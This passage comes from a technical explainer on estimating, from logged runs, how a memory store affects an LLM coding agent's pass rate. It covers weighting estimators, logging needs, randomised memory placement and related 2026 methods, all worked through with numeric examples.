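In the log of 200 bugs from the first section, the scaffold attached memory to easy bugs with a propensity of 0.2 and to hard bugs with a propensity of 0.8. If the target policy uses memory on every bug, runs without memory get a weight of zero. Runs with memory get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 on easy bugs and 1/0.8 = 1.25 on hard ones. The table shows the number of passes multiplied by these weights.

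| Target policy | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for every bug | 18 × 5 = 90 | 24 × 1.25 = 30 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Memory for no bugs | 64 × 1.25 = 80 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Memory for easy bugs only | 18 × 5 = 90 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 110 of 200 (55%) |

The first two rows differ by the true uplift of 10 points. The third row evaluates a rule that the company has never used.

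The method assumes the propensities are right. If the analyst didn't know that difficulty mattered and used 0.5 for every bug, all the weights would be 2, and the estimates would just be the raw pass rates, 42% with memory and 68% without.

Correct propensities don't guarantee a precise estimate. The 18 easy bugs that the agent fixed with memory contribute 90 of the 120 passes in the first row, so the estimate would change a lot if a few of them had gone differently. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which tests these methods on advertising data, says the estimate's variance grows roughly with the range of the inverse propensities. It also warns that the usual confidence intervals are probably wrong when some inverse propensities are very large compared with the number of records.

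### Dividing by the weights

Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the table, both are 200, so the estimates are the same. If the agent had by chance received memory on 25 easy bugs instead of 20, and had fixed 22 of them, the plain estimate would rise to (110 + 30)/200 = 70%. The weights would add up to 225, so the self-normalised estimate would be 140/225 = 62%, which is closer to the true 60%.

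The correction usually reduces noise but adds a small bias. In simulations for *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalising reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others, and sometimes increased it slightly.

Reweighting logged runs fails badly when the target policy makes choices that never appear in the log. If the scaffold had never attached memory to a hard bug, the only evidence on memory would be the 18 passes on 20 easy bugs. The true pass rate for using memory on every bug is 60%. Plain weighting would estimate it as 18 × 5/200 = 45%, in effect counting all the hard bugs as failures. Self-normalised weighting would give 90/100 = 90%, in effect treating hard bugs as easy. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how this error can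 mislead a search for the best policy, because a policy can raise its estimated value by making choices outside the logged range.

The average weight should be close to 1, so the 0.5 in this example is a warning. The same check can reveal wrong propensities. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports average weights that deviate from 1 as a sign of a mismatch between the model in training and the one that generated the samples.

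### Adding a model of the outcome

The direct method instead fits a model that predicts whether a run passes, and averages the model's predictions under the target policy. It needs no propensities, but any bias in those predictions carries over to the estimate.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted runs to correct them:

estimate = average prediction under the target policy + (1/n) × sum over runs of weight × (Y − prediction)

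Suppose a poor model predicts that the agent with memory will fix 80% of the easy bugs and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 65%. On the 20 easy bugs that had memory, it predicts 16 passes and the log has 18. On the 80 hard ones, it predicts 40 and the log has 24. The correction is

[(18 − 16) × 5 + (24 − 40) × 1.25] / 200 = −5 points

and the estimate is 60%, as it should be. If the analyst instead had the right model and wrongly used a propensity of 0.5 everywhere, the errors would sum to zero in both groups and the estimate would again be 60%. With the poor model and the wrong propensities together, it would be 51%.

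Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the doubly robust estimator is accurate if either the model of the outcome or the model of the past policy is good. They also found that it had lower variance than earlier methods. But if difficulty affected which bugs got memory and the log contains nothing about difficulty, the analyst can't get either model right.

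For logs like the one in the example, the standard error of the estimated uplift is about 13 points with inverse propensity weighting, 8 with self-normalised weights, and 6.5 with a doubly robust estimator whose model has the right pass rates. A new experiment that randomised 200 bugs with a fair coin and compared the two pass rates would have a standard error of 7 points. So a log with known propensities can be about as informative as a new experiment of the same size, if the analyst chooses a good estimator.

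The company should also choose a rule using one log and evaluate it using a separate one, to avoid the false gains that Zhang and Long found when replaying noisy runs.

### What the log must record

For each question, Behnam and Wang record the contents of the memory store, the question and its context, the memories that reached the model, and the score of the answer. They fix the random part of the selection in advance, so they can read each memory's propensity from the plan. A log of coding runs should contain:

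- everything the scaffold used to make its choice, such as the bug report and the number of matching notes, saved as it was at the time
- the notes that were available to choose from
- the choice itself and the text that the model actually received
- the propensity of that choice
- the result of every run, including crashes and timeouts
- the versions of the model, the scaffold and the store.

Propensities are hard to reconstruct after the runs. An analyst can estimate them from the other logged fields, but must then assume that the log contains everything that affected both the choice and the result. If the scaffold follows a fixed rule, such as attaching memory whenever at least three notes match, every propensity is 0 or 1, and positivity fails. The company could make its future logs much more useful by having the scaffold do the opposite of its rule in a random 10% of runs. The propensities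 would then be 0.9 and 0.1, so no weight would be above 10.

Analysts often limit the weights by setting a minimum propensity. Behnam and Wang, for example, set the minimum for estimated propensities at 0.01 when they analyse logs without randomisation, so no weight exceeds 100. This prevents a single run from dominating but adds some bias, and it can't provide evidence about a choice that never occurred.

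### Memories that the search never retrieves

The hardest cases involve single memories, because a search may never return some of them. Behnam and Wang's method, Causal Memory Policy, starts from the formula mentioned in the first section. For a memory m and a question q,

effect of having m in the store = P(search retrieves m for q) × effect of m once retrieved

If the search has zero probability of retrieving a memory, that memory looks worthless in the logs even if it is useful. Collecting more logs with the same search doesn't help, and neither does deleting memories from the store at random.

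In one of Behnam and Wang's examples, the question is which streaming service a user started using most recently. The answer is Disney+, and a relevant memory mentions a Disney+ free trial "last month". The search ranked this memory 23rd out of 458, and only the top six reached the model. Behnam and Wang had the model answer the question 90 times, each time giving every memory a 10% chance of being dropped from the store. The Disney+ memory could have reached the top six only if at least 17 of the 22 memories above it had been dropped in the same run, and the model received the same text all 90 times. The estimated effect was 0.000, with a standard error of 0.000. A developer who saw only those numbers would conclude that the memory was certainly worthless.

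To test such memories, Behnam and Wang reserve some of the places in the context for memories drawn at random. In their main experiment, the search fills four of the six places, and the other two go to memories from a pool of about 32. Over 90 runs, this gives 180 randomly filled places, or five or six for each memory. They divide these places evenly because independent draws would have left about a third of the memories with fewer than five places. A memory that gets a random place in 6 of the 90 runs has a propensity of 6/90, or about 0.07.

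They then use self-normalised weighting. Because a memory's propensity is the same in every run, the weights cancel, and the estimate is

effect of m = average score in runs with m − average score in runs without m

Six runs with the Disney+ memory in the context gave a rough estimate of +0.704, with a standard error of 0.329. The 90 runs that randomised the store had provided no information about that memory.

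### How often this happens

On LongMemEval, the search never retrieved 61 of the 113 required memories (54%). On LoCoMo, it missed 67% of the 359 required question-memory pairs. These rates depend on the set-up. The LongMemEval questions all needed several memories, the search used a small embedding model, and only six memories could reach the language model. The memory system Mem0, which returned 20 results, missed about 28%. Returning slightly more results wouldn't solve the problem, however. Mem0 would have had to return 138 of the 291 memories in an average store to find half of the required ones it had missed.

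Behnam and Wang measured how well the estimates separated required memories from the rest using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen required memory gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unrequired one. Guessing scores 0.50. Randomising the store scored 0.54, and randomising the context scored 0.66 with the same number of runs. The two methods did equally well on memories that the search nearly always found, so the improvement came from testing memories that randomising the store never tested.

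A required memory isn't always useful by itself, so we can't expect any method to score 1. One question was how many hours a user had spent gaming, and the correct answer, 140, was the sum of hours from several memories. Adding a memory about one 10-hour game lowered the score by 0.256, because the model tended to output that game's hours as the total. Across the LongMemEval questions, the share of correct answers stayed near 20% until the search had found all the required memories, then rose to 73%.

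The experiment also had an advantage that a company wouldn't have. Behnam and Wang put the required memories into the pool themselves, along with 20 that ranked highly and 10 chosen at random. They tried three practical ways of choosing a pool without knowing the answer, and these found almost none of the required memories. Putting the whole store in the pool is expensive, because the number of runs grows in proportion to the pool:

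runs needed = exposures per memory × size of pool / random places per run

Five exposures each for 487 memories, with two random places, would take about 1,220 runs for a single question.

Replaying one question 90 times is also closer to an experiment than to an ordinary log, where each request appears once. On LoCoMo, Behnam and Wang spread the runs over about 30 questions per conversation. When they averaged each memory's effect across those questions, the AUC was only 0.55, compared with 0.51 for randomising the store. The AUC reached 0.78 on the required memories when they estimated effects separately for each question.

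Average F1 was also lower with the random places, at 0.197 instead of 0.223, though the difference is well within chance. The largest drops were on two questions that the normal search had already served well. Even with the reserved places, if the search always puts a memory in its top four, the log contains no run without that memory. Behnam and Wang randomly excluded such memories, which supplied the missing runs but raised the AUC by less than 0.01.

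### From estimates to a rule for keeping memories

Deleting a memory is harder to undo than keeping one, so Behnam and Wang delete a memory only when its estimated effect is clearly negative. If a wrong deletion does ten times as much damage as a wrong decision to keep, their formula sets the threshold for deletion at 0.9 standard errors below zero. This rule deleted 116 memories, 6 of them required, when it used estimates from the randomised context. It deleted 138, 15 of them required, when it used estimates from the randomised store.

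However, none of the tested rules for keeping memories did better than keeping everything. The company has to decide what to keep before it knows the next question, and a memory's effect on one question is a poor guide to its effect on another. Of 109 required memories on LoCoMo, 77 were needed for only one of 30 questions, so averaging over questions almost erased their effects. Keeping every memory that had helped with at least one question led to no useful deletions, because almost every memory met that condition. On new questions, no estimate's correlation with a memory's actual contribution exceeded about 0.1, while the benchmark's labels reached 0.29.

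Much simpler rules were also safer. Among the 30 memories that the system had accessed least often, required memories appeared at no more than 0.11 times the rate expected by chance. Among memories picked using the estimates from the randomised context, they appeared at 0.68 times that rate. Behnam and Wang therefore present their method as a way to measure a memory's effect on a given question, and don't claim that it can be used to decide which memories to keep.

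All these results come from one model answering questions, with one set of memories per answer. A coding agent may search its memory store many times in a run, and each search depends on what the agent has done so far.

### When every run contains five notes

A log can also fail to show whether notes help at all, even if the search varies which notes it returns. Suppose every run contains five notes, and an analyst models the pass rate as a baseline plus a value for each note in the run. Raising every note's value by 2 points and lowering the baseline by 10 gives the same predictions. The analyst can therefore use the log to compare notes with each other, but not with having no note.

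Behnam proves a general version of this result. If the analysis allows for joint effects among up to d notes, the number of notes per run must take more than d different values across the log, however many runs it contains. In the simplest case, d = 1, the company could meet this requirement by sometimes retrieving three notes instead of five. Including some runs with no notes would also let it measure the baseline directly.

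### Why long runs are harder

Suppose the scaffold makes ten choices in a run, flipping a fair coin each time to decide whether to add a note. The company wants to know how the agent would do if the scaffold always added one. A run's weight is the product of the weights for its choices, so a run with all ten notes has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and any other run has a weight of zero.

A log of 1,024 runs contains one matching run on average. If exactly one run matches, the estimated pass rate is 100% if that run passed and 0% if it failed. There is a 37% chance that no runs match, in which case the plain estimate is 0%. If two runs match and both passed, the plain estimate is 200%. Self-normalising would reduce that to 100%, but the estimate would still be based on two runs.

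The effective sample size measures how much information the weighted runs contain:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the log of 200 bugs, the weights of the 100 runs with memory add up to 200, and the squared weights add up to 625. The effective sample size is 200²/625 = 64, so these runs are about as informative as 64 equally weighted runs. If only one of 1,024 runs matches, the effective sample size is 1. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen's advice to reject an estimate if the effective sample size is less than 1% of the number of runs.

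Even a small change in policy can fail this test if it applies to enough choices. If the scaffold adds a note at each choice with probability 0.5 in the log and 0.6 under the target policy, the effective sample size is about 68% of the log after 10 choices, 2% after 100, and less than 1% after about 118.

A log can have a good effective sample size without covering the target policy. When runs on hard bugs never included memory, the 20 runs with memory all had a weight of 5, so the effective sample size was 20 out of 200, well above the limit. The average weight of 0.5 revealed the missing coverage, so an analyst should check both numbers.

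The company can avoid multiplying many weights together by randomising once per run. If one coin flip at the start turns the memory on or off, the run's weight for either policy is 2 or 0, however long the run lasts. The agent's later actions need no weights, because the same model with the same context would choose them with the same probabilities under the target policy. Evaluating a new model from an old model's logs is much harder, because the two models would give different probabilities to every action.

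*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the product in another way. It compares how often the two policies reach each situation, instead of how likely each is to produce the whole run. This works well when runs often return to similar situations, but a coding agent's situation includes everything it has read and done so far, so it rarely repeats.

### Simulating the missing runs

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid weights by training a simulator on logged runs to predict what the environment will return after each action. The new agent reads each prediction in a compressed numerical form and chooses its next action, and this repeats until the simulator predicts the end of the task. Another part of the system predicts the reward, which is averaged over many simulated runs to estimate the agent's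 value.

They tested this method on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and shopping, using four sets of logs from older or more general models. For each new agent, they made five versions, replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, and ran them all in the real environment to find their true ranking. The method's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real performance over six comparisons. The average was 0.48 for self-normalised weighting, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for plain weighting. When half of the actions were random, the ratios of the runs' probabilities under the new and old agents ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so weighting was unlikely to work. Some of its apparent successes came from rounding errors in these extreme numbers.

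This test is easier than measuring the uplift from a memory store. An agent that acts at random half the time should be much worse than one that doesn't, while memory might change the pass rate by only a few points. Five of the six comparisons included only five versions, and the lowest correlation, 0.67, has a confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.00. Liu and colleagues also evaluate only the order of the versions. A simulator could rank memory above no memory correctly without reliably estimating the difference.

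The method assumes that the simulator learns the environment well enough from the old runs, and errors can still build up from step to step. It also needs access to the agent's model beyond its text output, which a company using a hosted model may not have. For the billing company, the simulator would have to predict whether new code passes its tests. Restoring the old code and running the tests would be simpler and more accurate. Simulation is more useful when real actions are expensive or irreversible, such as paying refunds.

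### Matching outputs by meaning

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) also uses weights but calculates them differently. It starts with an old model's answers that people have graded and a new model's answers that nobody has graded. An automatic judge scores both sets. The method represents each answer, along with its prompt, as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. It then weights the old answers so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones. It measures this resemblance using optimal transport, which finds the least total distance needed to move the weighted old points onto the new ones.

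The estimate has the same form as the doubly robust one:

estimate = judge's average score on new answers + sum over old answers of weight × (human grade − judge's score)

If the judge scores short answers too high and the new model writes many of them, the old model's graded short answers get more weight, and the correction grows.

In one test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method estimated how often GPT-4 would win against other models. With one way of combining several small judges, its average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the doubly robust estimator. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 1.0 and 6.5 points. The method's advantage was less consistent when the researchers represented the texts by simple word counts. The doubly robust estimator was then slightly better in one of four comparisons and tied in another.

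The method's two main assumptions are that the old answers cover the parts of the space where the new ones fall, and that the judge makes similar errors on answers that are close together. The second is doubtful for code, where changing one character can break a working fix without moving it far in the space. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem for an agent's observations, because a general-purpose text encoder may place two texts that differ only by the word "not" very close together.

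The method also needs new answers from the target model, so the company would still have to run its agent with and without memory and would save only the grading. That saves little when automatic tests grade each fix, but more when an engineer has to review it. Xiang and colleagues have tested the method only on single responses and leave multi-step interactions to future work.

### Running only what the log lacks

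Logs and experiments can also be combined. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, keep the old runs and choose a limited number of new ones to fill the gaps. They measure the gaps by

mismatch = sum over situations and choices of (share under target policy)² / (share in the data)

This equals 1 when the data match the target policy exactly, and becomes infinite if the data lack something the target policy would do.

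In the earlier log where memory was never used on hard bugs, it was used in 20 runs on easy ones. The company wants to know the pass rate with memory on an even mix of both. Handling another 20 bugs under the old rule would leave the mismatch infinite. If the company instead makes 20 new runs with memory, split evenly between easy and hard bugs, the mismatch is 7.3, and the full set of 220 runs is worth about 30 runs under the target policy (220 / 7.3). If all 20 new runs are on hard bugs, the mismatch is 5.5 and the data are worth 40.

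The company can choose which bugs to run the agent on. In a longer task, an agent has to reach a situation before it can try anything there. Li and colleagues' method therefore plans whole runs that are likely to pass through the poorly covered situations, and revises the plan as results come in. It gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on a grid world, a simulated moon landing and recorded driving data, but Li and colleagues did not test it on language-model agents.

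Combining old and new runs is safe only if nothing else has changed between them, which was doubtful for Kang and colleagues' older baseline runs. The company should therefore also rerun a random sample of the logged bugs under their original conditions. If the pass rate has clearly changed, the company should exclude the old runs and test both arms again.
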